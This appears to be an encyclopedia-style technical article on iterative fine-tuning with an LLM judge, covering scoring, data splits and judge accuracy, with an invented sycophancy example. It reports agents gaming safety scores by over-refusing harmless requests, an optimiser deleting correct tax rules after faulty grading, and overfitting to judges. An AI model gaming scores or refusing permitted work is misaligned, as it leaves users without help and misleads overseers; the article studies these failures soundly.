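# Refining Fine-Tuning Data with an LLM Judge in the Loop

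## What the loop is and where it came from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. Refining fine-tuning data with an LLM judge in the loop is a way to find the right examples by trial. A developer fine-tunes the model, has a second language model (the judge) grade its answers to a fixed set of questions, works out what the failed answers have in common, changes the training examples accordingly, and trains again. Developers use the method to remove unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, and to raise accuracy on narrow tasks, such as sorting customer requests by intent.

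The simpler approach is to train once on a static dataset, which the developer prepares beforehand and does not change in response to errors. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, a paper from the company Fastino Labs, argue that this leaves out most of the work, because the hard part of adapting a small model is deciding which data to collect, which failures matter and when to stop. A larger dataset can produce a worse model than a smaller, cleaner one, and a model can improve on one kind of input while getting worse on another. A developer who trains only once is unlikely to notice either problem.

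### The parts

The target model is the model that the developer fine-tunes and grades. The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which the developer supplies, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, examples of correct responses to prompts. Take a prompt x and an example answer that consists of the pieces y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce the loss

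L = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each piece of the answer after the prompt and the pieces before it. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is any good, so SFT teaches a bad example as readily as a good one.

Many loops train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead of the whole model. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096. Training changes only these two. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025) and *MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) both use r = 32, which for a matrix of this size means training 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. The saving matters when a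 developer trains the same model dozens of times. An adapter is also easy to discard. *MM-DataLoop* starts every round from the same base model with a fresh adapter, so no round starts from weights trained in an earlier one.

The judge is a language model that grades the target model's answers against written criteria. Tasks where the right answer is a number or a letter can do without one, because a simple rule can compare the answer with the answer key, as Peng and colleagues do. Such a rule cannot tell whether an assistant has politely abandoned a true statement. For questions like this, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. With each query, they told it whether the query was harmful and what response to expect, so the judge had less to work out.

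The data writer is the language model or agent that adds, rewrites, relabels or reweights training examples. (An agent is a language model that can run programs and choose its own next steps.) It works from errors on the validation set, which contains the questions whose graded answers guide the next change to the data. Some papers call this the development set. A separate held-out set contains questions that no step of the loop uses until the developer has chosen the final model. Atreja and colleagues use "held-out validation set" for the questions their agent iterates against, but those questions are a validation set as defined here.

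### The algorithm and a running example

One pass through training, grading, error analysis and change of data is a round. The model that a round produces, together with its dataset and settings, is a candidate. In outline:

1. Train. Fine-tune the starting model on the current dataset, which gives a candidate.
2. Grade. Put every validation question to the candidate and let the judge pass or fail each answer.
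3. Diagnose. Sort the failed answers into failure categories, that is, described kinds of input on which the model errs.
4. Change the data. Let the data writer add, rewrite, relabel or reweight examples to address those categories, without copying validation questions into the training set.
5. Retrain. Go back to step 1 with the new dataset and keep a record of every candidate.
6. Select. Discard the candidates that fail a capability check, a test of whether the model has lost general ability, and take the best of the rest by validation score.
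7. Stop when the score meets its target, when further rounds bring no improvement or when the budget runs out. Only then run the chosen candidate on the held-out set.

Some systems continue training from the last candidate instead of returning to the starting model, and some let the agent change the learning rate and other settings along with the data.

In an invented example, a company has an assistant that answers factual questions. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the assistant correctly names Canberra. The user objects that it is Sydney, and the assistant apologises and agrees. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, define as caving to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. The company's validation set consists of 400 short conversations. In 200,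 the assistant's first answer is right and the user wrongly contradicts it, so the assistant should keep its answer. In the other 200, the first answer is wrong and the user corrects it, so the assistant should accept the correction. Zhang and colleagues paired the two situations the same way in their work on sycophancy.

The first half of the queries gives the safety failure rate, which is the share of harmful or misleading queries on which the model misbehaves, here by giving in to a user who is wrong. The second half gives the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless queries on which the model is wrongly defensive. The term "over-refusal" most naturally describes models that turn down innocent requests, but it also covers an assistant that clings to its own mistake. If the judge fails 80 of the 200 answers in the first half and 10 of the 200 in the second before any fine-tuning,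 the safety failure rate is 40% and the over-refusal rate is 5%. An assistant that never changed its mind would have a safety failure rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone.

In the diagnosis step, the developer finds that the user cites someone who ought to know ("my professor told me") in 45 of the 80 failures, and records the failure category "user cites a false authority". The data writer then produces conversations about other facts in which the user cites an authority wrongly and the assistant keeps its correct answer. It should also produce conversations in which the authority is right and the assistant accepts the correction. Without these, the target model might learn to reject any claim attributed to a professor, and would then fail on the second half of the validation set instead of the first.

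### Filtering, reinforcement learning and prompt optimisation

Developers also use judges to filter data once, before training. They gather a large pool of examples, have the judge score each one, discard the weak ones and train on the rest. The judge need not see any answers from the target model. Some one-off pipelines come closer to the loop. As a baseline for A3, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers from the target model, rewrote those answers and fine-tuned on the result. The target model's initial weaknesses shaped that dataset, but the pipeline did not update it to address errors that remained after training. A loop can also include a filter. In the system of Song and colleagues, a separate LLM scores each batch of new examples and returns weak batches for rewriting.

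Reinforcement learning gives the judge a much more direct hold on the model. The target model produces an answer y to a prompt x, the judge gives it a score r(x, y), and in the simplest version the training step moves the weights in the direction

r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make the answer more probable. Answers with high scores gain probability in proportion to the score. In reinforcement fine-tuning as OpenAI's *Model optimization* sets it out, the developer accordingly has to define a grader for the model's behaviour as part of the training job. In the loop the score never enters the loss. The judge acts on the model's weights only through which examples the developer trains on. Between rounds its scores also help to decide which finished candidate to keep, but that choice leaves the weights of each candidate as they were.

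A failed answer therefore changes nothing until a person or program writes or alters an example because of it, and a person can read that example before the model is trained on it. The loop is also slower than reinforcement learning, because it gets one set of grades per trained candidate, whereas a reinforcement learner gets a signal from every answer it samples. Atreja and colleagues note that their validation score has "no useful gradient", since every evaluation requires a complete training run. They treat the procedure as a search in which an agent reasons about why a dataset did well or badly. Reinforcement learning terms can still describe the data writer, whose reward in *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) is the target model's performance.

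The border between the loop and reinforcement learning is not perfectly sharp. If a developer samples answers from the target model, keeps those that the judge passes and fine-tunes on them, the first training step is, up to a constant, the reinforcement step given above, with r = 1 for a pass and r = 0 for a fail. The loop differs more from reinforcement learning when more of its new examples contain new questions with answers from a source other than the target model.

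The indirect route does not protect the model from a bad judge either. If the judge in the running example tends to pass any answer that sounds confident, it will under-report confident errors in every round, the data writer will not address them, and the final selection will favour confident candidates. The result is overfitting to the judge, where the judge's score rises without a matching rise in true quality. A separate danger is drift, where changes that the loop's score does not measure build up in the data or the model over the rounds. For instance, the assistant's answers might grow steadily longer while both of its rates improve.

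Prompt optimisation follows much the same cycle but leaves the model's weights unchanged. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a sequence in which a team defines its requirements, tests the system, categorises the failures and then adjusts the prompt, the retrieval logic (the code that fetches documents for the model to read) or the choice of model. Changing the prompt is a sensible first step because it is quick to do and to undo. However, the instructions take up room in every request. Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM2LLM*, in favour of fine-tuning, that long prompts add delay and cost each time the model runs. In A3, Zhang and colleagues offer automatic prompt optimisation as a lighter alternative to fine-tuning, though they found it less effective in their experiments.

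### From hand-written fixes to agents

People ran the loop before language models could. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that detected offensive messages and asked crowdworkers to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers added these messages to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process with the new one, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. The workers both wrote and judged the data. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

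The results already show the method's main benefit and its main drawback. The researchers measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On test messages from all three adversarial rounds, the looped classifier scored 67.6 and the comparison classifier 41.8. The looped classifier had an advantage because its training data came from the same procedure as these test messages. On the Wikipedia comments the project started with, the looped classifier scored 78.0, down from the original classifier's 83.3, while the comparison classifier dropped only to 82.1.

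Developers of language models worked this way for years, though less formally. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends collecting examples that target the remaining issues when a fine-tuned model's results are disappointing. Khan and colleagues describe engineers who look through evaluations for weaknesses, create data using intuition and rules of thumb, train the model, and revise the data after seeing how it performs. Language models took over parts of this work one at a time. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) presented in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, a language model proposed tests and a person checked and organised them. Once this process had found enough bugs, the person fixed them, for example by fine-tuning, and went back to testing.

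A year later, *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT for every role except that of the target model, which was built on LLaMA, an open model from Meta. ChatGPT supplied the example answers, graded the target model's answers against its own and wrote new instructions. It scored both answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, then scored them again in reverse order, because LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position. An instruction counted as hard if ChatGPT's answer scored at least one point higher. ChatGPT wrote equal numbers of new instructions modelled on hard and easy ones, and the easy ones were meant to keep the target model from forgetting what it could already do. Each of three rounds added 6,000 instructions to the initial 52,000. The pool of graded instructions began as a copy of the training pool and absorbed each new batch, so Lion had no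 separate validation set. Because ChatGPT was teacher, judge and data writer, no other model could catch its mistakes.

In 2024, researchers turned to the problem of making new training examples from a model's errors. Lee and colleagues had a teacher model write new examples based on the training questions that a student model got wrong. Khan and colleagues built an environment for testing systems that write training data automatically. In 2025, Song and colleagues used errors from both the training set and a validation set, and grouped the validation errors into patterns that guided the new examples. *LoopTool* (2025) applied a closed loop to models that call software tools, adding hard cases and correcting faulty labels in the existing data.

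By 2026 agents were running entire loops, helped by the short training times of small models. Atreja and colleagues report training their text-generating models in 10 to 30 minutes, and Chen and colleagues allow their automated researchers about half an hour on a single graphics processor per attempt. In the loop described in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), several agents divide the work. One assigns failed responses to categories, a second sets a quota of new examples for each category and language, and a third writes the examples, removes duplicates and screens them for leaked test questions. A main agent tracks the workflow and decides which version of the model to keep.

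The amount of work left to people varies considerably. In Peng and colleagues' project, researchers still helped choose the data in each round, alongside the language model's proposals. Chen and colleagues leave the method and the data to their agents but fix the benchmarks themselves. Pioneer Agent can start from just a plain-language description of the task, in which case a single agent assembles both the training data and the validation questions that measure its success.

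## Defining the score and splitting the data

Before the first round, the developer has to decide what counts as an improvement and which questions will measure it. A poor choice harms both the data writing and the final selection, because both rely on the resulting scores.

### Why one rate is not enough

A model can reduce its safety failure rate to zero by refusing every request, just as the assistant in the running example can by never changing its mind. Agents that search for high scores do find this strategy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, teams of agents trained a small model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Each team worked against a single benchmark. On StrongREJECT, one of these benchmarks, candidates that refused too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of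 the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while candidates that stayed within the limit on refusals closed 43.1%. The most extreme candidate answered only 6% of harmless requests.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a plausible reason why ordinary safety training pushes in this direction. It argues that a model trained to refuse harmful queries learns to react to cues in their wording, and that many of those cues are harmless in themselves. An assistant that learned to reject any claim attributed to a professor would be an example.

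The same thing happens with sycophancy. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer. Three models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted the correction in only 27.4% to 46.7% of cases. When the models were prompted to reason step by step instead of being fine-tuned, they accepted it in 60.9% to 75.2% of cases, but they also gave in to most mistaken users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) recommends testing whether a model still changes its answer when it should, since a drop in measured sycophancy may only mean the model has become more stubborn.

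For sycophancy, the definition of the over-refusal rate takes some care. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure two rates:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure / all initially correct answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all initially wrong answers

In their tests, pressure means that the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, while evidence means a reference note that supports the right answer. The over-refusal rate in the running example corresponds to one minus the updating rate, except that the company's users may offer no evidence. If a user just says "it's Canberra" or "it's Sydney", the assistant has only its existing knowledge to tell which correction is right. The company should therefore include some corrections with evidence, so that the second half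 of the validation set also tests whether the assistant can learn from a user.

Ma and colleagues trained four models to withstand pressure. The training made three of them yield less on all four datasets, but in nine of those twelve cases the model also updated less on evidence for at least one of the two ways of presenting it. In the worst case yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and updating by about 50. They used preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but found the same trade-off with supervised fine-tuning.

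The formulas above divide by the number of questions that the model itself first got right or wrong. Training can change which questions those are, which can distort comparisons between candidates. The company avoids this by writing the assistant's first answer into each conversation, so that every candidate gets the same 200 mistaken users and the same 200 correct ones. The limit on reply length should also stay the same in every round because, according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before it answers.

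The third measurement is the capability check. A candidate can pass both halves of the validation set and still have lost its ability to do arithmetic or follow instructions. Lost capability can also make the safety figures misleading, because nonsense contains no harmful instructions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows examples in which fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers and safety judgments of those answers were unreliable.

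### Weighted scores and hard limits

With several measurements, a developer can add them up or turn some of them into conditions. A weighted score for the running example might be

score = 100 − w · (safety failure rate) − (1 − w) · (over-refusal rate)

with both rates in per cent and w between 0 and 1. The table compares the original assistant, two invented candidates and an assistant that never changes its answer.

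| Assistant | Safety failure rate | Over-refusal rate | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 5% | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| Candidate A | 4% | 20% | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| Candidate B | 10% | 6% | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 100% | 50.0 | 90.0 |

The weight w sets how much safety failures count relative to over-refusals. At w = 0.9, one point of safety failure counts as much as nine points of over-refusal, and the useless assistant in the last row scores within half a point of Candidate B. For any w above about 0.70, the useless assistant scores better than the one the company started with. Few developers could say in advance what weight they think is right, and a slightly wrong one may go unnoticed until an agent has exploited it for fifty rounds.

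A hard limit is a condition that no score can override. Zhang and colleagues aimed for the lowest over-refusal rate while keeping the safety failure rate below 5% and capability loss to at most 1%. By this rule, Candidate A is eligible and B is not. But the rule sets no ceiling on over-refusal, so without Candidate A it would select the assistant that never changes its answer. If the company adds a ceiling of 10%, none of the four is eligible. A weighted score would not reveal this, because it always produces a winner. However, pass or fail alone gives the agent little guidance, since an over-refusal rate of 11% fails just as 100% does.

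Most developers will want both limits to decide which candidates are eligible and a score to rank them. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) combines them in this way, as do Chen and colleagues. In one run, Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten kinds of failure at once in GLM-4-32B, an open model. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48.02 out of 100 and beat the eventual winner, which scored 21.61, on nine of the ten. But it failed the limit on over-refusal, as did every candidate that scored between the two, so the limit reduced the winning score by more than half. It is debatable whether the limit was too strict, because the judge rated over-refusal from 1 (best) to 10 and the rejected candidate averaged only 1.871. A developer who would accept that many refusals should loosen the limit before the run starts, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust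 it to admit a favourite candidate.

Limits also have to suit the precision of the test. Chen and colleagues disqualify a candidate only if its 95% confidence interval on a capability test lies entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule allows losses of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, so it catches little short of a collapse. The instruction-following score did fall in all ten methods they report. Zhang and colleagues set a 1% limit, which is too tight for their tests. Their capability results have margins of error of around 2.5 points, so a candidate can pass or fail by chance.

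### Combining several tests

A developer often has more than one test of the same fault, and raw scores on them are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues convert each score into a closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is the best possible score. If the assistant handles 60% of mistaken users correctly at the start and 90% after a few rounds, its closed fraction is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. A value of 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means the model has got worse.

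They then combine the fractions c₁, …, cₙ by their geometric mean, (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n), which they set to zero if any test stays at or below its baseline. Suppose one candidate has a fraction of 0.5 on each of three tests and another has 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but their geometric means are 0.5 and 0. The second candidate has probably learned something about two of the tests rather than lost the fault, and the arithmetic mean would not show this.

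The geometric mean also pushes the search to improve the weakest test, even when no score is zero. If G is the geometric mean, a small rise in cᵢ raises G at a rate of G / (n · cᵢ). For a candidate that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a small gain on the last test raises G nine times as much as the same gain on the first.

This severity is a problem when there are many tests, especially if the model already does well on some and has little room to improve. Chen and colleagues, whose runs covered ten kinds of failure, therefore took the geometric mean over only the kinds that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A candidate with nine fractions of 0.4 and one of 0 scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 instead of 0, while one with a single fraction of 0.9 and nine of 0 scores 0.09. However, this formula treats a kind of failure that got worse the same as one that didn't change, so they needed a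 further limit to catch regressions.

Over-refusal fits badly into such a mean. The assistant starts with an over-refusal rate of 5%, which is a score of 0.95. A candidate that cut safety failures from 40% to 4% but left over-refusal unchanged would have a closed fraction of 0 on over-refusal, and so a total of 0. If the over-refusal rate rose to 10%, the fraction would be (0.90 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = −1. The formula suits faults with room for improvement, but a limit works better for a rate that is already good and only has to stay good.

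### Splitting by question or by category

The usual random split, question by question, works poorly for generated data, which tend to consist of many variations on a few ideas. For example, the user might say "my professor told me it's Sydney" in one conversation and "my geography teacher says it's Sydney" in another. A random split may well put the first in the training set and the second in the validation set, and the assistant then passes the second because it was trained on the first.

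In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) randomly split 250 questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves and fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy on the untouched half rose from 66.0% to between 86.0% and 87.9%, the same gain as on the rewritten half. Accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed near 28%, but this is only weak evidence that the gain did not carry over, because guessing would score about 24%. With MBPP, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose by 7.2 points on the unseen half and also rose on the related benchmark HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Because the unseen half improved in both experiments, a developer could not have used it to tell whether the gain extended beyond the benchmark.

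Telling the data writer not to copy validation questions does not solve this, and neither do the usual filters, which mostly look for shared strings of text. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filtering methods to reworded duplicates of benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

To find out how the assistant copes with new kinds of pressure, the company has to keep whole failure categories out of the loop. Suppose that its conversations cover eight categories. Before the first round it sets aside two, "user quotes an invented document" and "user claims that the fact has recently changed", together with their harmless counterparts, in which the document is genuine or the fact really has changed. The other six supply the training data and the 400 validation conversations. After several rounds the safety failure rate on the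 validation set is 4%, and a fresh random sample from the same six categories gives about 4% as well. On the two reserved categories it is 25%. If 30% of the mistaken users whom the assistant meets in practice use some kind of pressure outside the six, and the reserved pair represents those kinds fairly, the assistant will give in to

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25% = 10.3%

of them, more than twice the rate that the validation set suggests.

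The company must choose the reserved categories before it analyses any errors, because any category found by reading failed validation answers is already in the validation set. A category reserved only for validation stays new only until the assistant fails on it, because the data writer then produces training examples of it for the next round. Zhang and colleagues accept this and draw training and validation questions from the same categories, keeping a tenth of the data, in separate categories, for the final test.

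Categories with different names can still have similar content. In A3, an agent invents each new category by making at most two changes to an earlier one, so many categories are closely related. If "user cites a professor" is in training and "user cites a doctor" is in reserve, the split is barely better than a random one. A3's splitting agent is supposed to reserve categories that differ substantially from those in training, such as the most complicated ones. The underlying facts also need to be separated, because an assistant that has repeatedly defended the answer "Canberra" against users citing professors may hold out against an invented document only because it has practised on that answer.

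### What a held-out test can show

Chen and colleagues distinguish held-out tests by what they change: the scenario, the domain or the format. A new-scenario test draws on the same source as the validation questions but uses situations that the loop has not used. For example, they held out some of the text-adventure games in a benchmark to test models for power-seeking. The two reserved categories in the running example also test new scenarios. A good result shows that the model has learned more than the particular situations in its training data, but the model may still have learned a quirk of the source, such as a stock phrase the generator uses to introduce every mistaken user.

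Even slight rephrasing can affect results. Beigi and colleagues replaced the user's usual challenge with one that meant much the same. LLaMA2 trained with their method gave truthful answers in 51.6% of cases under the usual wording and 38.9% under the new one. For a rival method, which fine-tuned selected parts of the network, the figure fell from 30.7% to 15.3%, close to the untrained model's 12.4%.

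A new domain means a dataset on a different subject, preferably one that other people built. For the company, this could be a set of conversations about drug doses or filing deadlines. Quirks of the original source no longer help here, so the test can expose a fix that worked only on that source. Chen and colleagues had agents work against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best candidate closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. A model may also fail on drug doses because it lacks medical knowledge, so the company should first check that the assistant can answer the questions when nobody contradicts it.

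A new format changes the task that surrounds the behaviour. The company's validation questions are all chats in which a user objects to an answer. In another format, the assistant might fill in a spreadsheet from a reliable source while a colleague's note in the margin gives a wrong figure. Success there would suggest that the assistant weighs claims on their merits wherever they appear, and hasn't just learned how to reply to objections. A new format is also the hardest of the three to pass, and a failure may mean only that the assistant is bad at spreadsheets. The company can rule out missing knowledge as the cause by keeping the facts familiar when it changes the format.

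## Testing the judge before relying on it

Every rate in the running example comes from counting the judge's verdicts, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. In an ordinary evaluation, a wrong verdict makes the score slightly less accurate. In the loop, it also leads the data writer to fix an answer that was fine or to overlook a fault. Before the first round, the developer therefore has to find out how often the judge flags good answers and how often it misses faults.

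### Writing the judge's instructions

The judge's criteria should come from someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends finding one expert in the subject, who marks each answer pass or fail and writes a critique explaining why. The critiques should be detailed enough for a new employee to follow, because some of them go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. The guide's rule of thumb is to start with about 30 answers and continue until no new kinds of failure appear.

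The company's expert will soon meet borderline cases. "I can see why you'd think so, but it's Canberra" clearly passes, but "You may be right, although I had Canberra" is harder to grade. The criteria need a rule for such cases, such as failing any answer that leaves open which city is the capital, however polite the wording.

The guide argues strongly against 1-to-5 scales, because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4 or what to do about either. Pass/fail verdicts miss partial improvement, which a scale would register, but they give the data writer the definite list of failures that the loop needs and make it easier to correct for the judge's errors.

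The judge should give its reasons before its grade. If it grades first, the grade cannot depend on the written reasons, and the judge will tend to write reasons that justify the grade.

In A3, the judge also received the type of query and the expected response. With this help, the company's judge doesn't have to know the capital of Australia, only check whether the assistant still says Canberra. But the expected response may be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system for reviewing contracts in which a faulty import had marked some non-compliant clauses as compliant. When an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge counted this as an error. The program that was improving the agent's prompt then deleted the tax rules from it.

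An expected response can also be too specific. Another of Wahi's judges failed an agent that had found the right problem, because the agent's explanation lacked a phrase from the reference explanation. The company should therefore tell the judge which fact the answer must keep, rather than give it a reference answer for comparison.

Some developers grade each answer several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge catches 90% of bad answers and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of three gradings catches 97.2%. But a judge that misunderstands a criterion will probably misunderstand it every time. Wahi found that re-running an unchanged set of tests typically changed the result by at most one case, which suggests that repetition would have removed few errors there. Different models are less likely to share a misunderstanding. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*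 (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that panels of several models improved the consistency of verdicts by up to 15%. Having a judge first write a rubric for the question cut contradictory verdicts on the same pair of answers by 16.1%. Greater consistency does not guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

### Measuring the judge against people

To measure the judge's accuracy, the company needs answers that people have also graded. Suppose its expert grades 300. The company uses 100 of them as tuning items, which supply the examples in the judge's prompt and show where the criteria need rewording. It sets aside the other 200 as test items and runs only the finished judge on them, as with the loop's own held-out set.

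The 200 test items consist of 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. The judge fails 90 of the bad answers and 5 of the good ones. Its sensitivity, the share of bad answers it fails, is therefore 0.90, and its specificity, the share of good answers it passes, is 0.95. Overall agreement with the expert is a simpler measure, but it can be misleading. If only 8% of the assistant's answers are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 92% of the time but finds no faults. The company should also measure the judge separately on the two halves of its validation set, because recognising an assistant that gives in is a different task from recognising one that refuses to correct a mistake.

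The expert makes mistakes too. When Feng and colleagues asked people to compare hard pairs of similar answers, about a third of the verdicts were inconsistent. A factual pass/fail question should be easier than choosing the better of two essays, but the company would still benefit from having a second person grade some of the items. If two people agree on only 90% of them, a judge that agrees with the expert on 92% has little room to improve.

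### Correcting the rate

Let θ be the true share of bad answers, p the share that the judge fails, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge fails some answers rightly and others wrongly, so

p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) · θ + (1 − Sp), and therefore

true rate θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Papers on LLM judges often define a positive as a correct answer, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

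If the company's judge fails 12% of answers, the true failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. If it fails 5%, the formula gives zero, because the judge wrongly fails one good answer in twenty and so would fail 5% of a flawless assistant's answers. The table shows the expected results for 200 conversations with mistaken users as the assistant improves.

| True safety failure rate | Observed rate | Bad answers failed | Good answers failed | Good answers as a share of all failures |
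|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.2% | 40.0% | 74.1 | 5.9 | 7% |
| 8.2% | 12.0% | 14.8 | 9.2 | 38% |
| 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 73% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The judge's errors hardly matter at the start, but by the time the true failure rate falls to 2%, nearly three quarters of the answers the data writer sets out to repair are good. The errors probably have something in common. If the judge mistakes courtesy for giving in, error analysis will produce a failure category such as "assistant acknowledges the user's view". The data writer will then write blunter answers, and the assistant will become ruder without becoming more truthful. The formula can't prevent this, because it corrects the rate but doesn't identify the wrong verdicts. Near the floor, a person should read the failed answers before the data writer sees them. Reading 13 short conversations takes a few minutes.

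The floor also affects hard limits. Zhang and colleagues required a safety failure rate below 5%. With the company's judge and 200 conversations, even a flawless candidate would meet that limit slightly less than half the time. The company should either apply the limit to the corrected rate or find a judge with higher specificity.

A corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because Se and Sp are estimates as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

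[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers that the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad test items. For the company, with n = 200 and 100 test items of each kind, the 95% interval around 8.2% runs from about 1% to about 15%. Grading more conversations with the judge is cheap and reduces the first term. The third term is tiny when failures are rare, so most of the human effort should go into good answers. The rule that Lee and colleagues propose would give the company about five good test items for every bad one.

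Since the company has to pay for human labels anyway, it could have its expert grade the assistant's answers directly. Lee and colleagues worked out which use of the labels gives the more precise estimate. For the company's judge, direct human grading is more precise once the true rate falls below about 7.6%, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. The strongest argument for the judge is that the company can reuse one set of labels for dozens of candidates, which assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

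### Comparing candidates

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. It compares two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but it appeared 12.7 points lower based on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. After correction with error rates shared between the two models, it appeared 33.0 points lower, and the confidence interval for that difference lay entirely below zero.

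The explanation is that the correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The company's judge has a J of 0.85. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies the effect of any mismatch between the error rates in the formula and the true ones. Estimating J separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points.

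A method called PPI++ did better. It takes the human grades on a sample of the candidate's own answers and adjusts them using the judge's grades:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ · (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate relies only on the human grades. In biology, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any corrected comparison. However, a small difference does not guarantee that the corrected comparison is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost level and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

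Candidates from one loop resemble each other more than models from two developers do, so the mismatch should usually be smaller. But every round changes how the assistant writes. Suppose a new candidate explains itself at greater length and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge would then flag 10% of a flawless candidate's answers, and the old correction would turn this into an estimated rate of 5.9%. The company should therefore have its expert grade a sample of answers from each serious contender, using the same questions for all of them.

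### Six attempts to improve a judge

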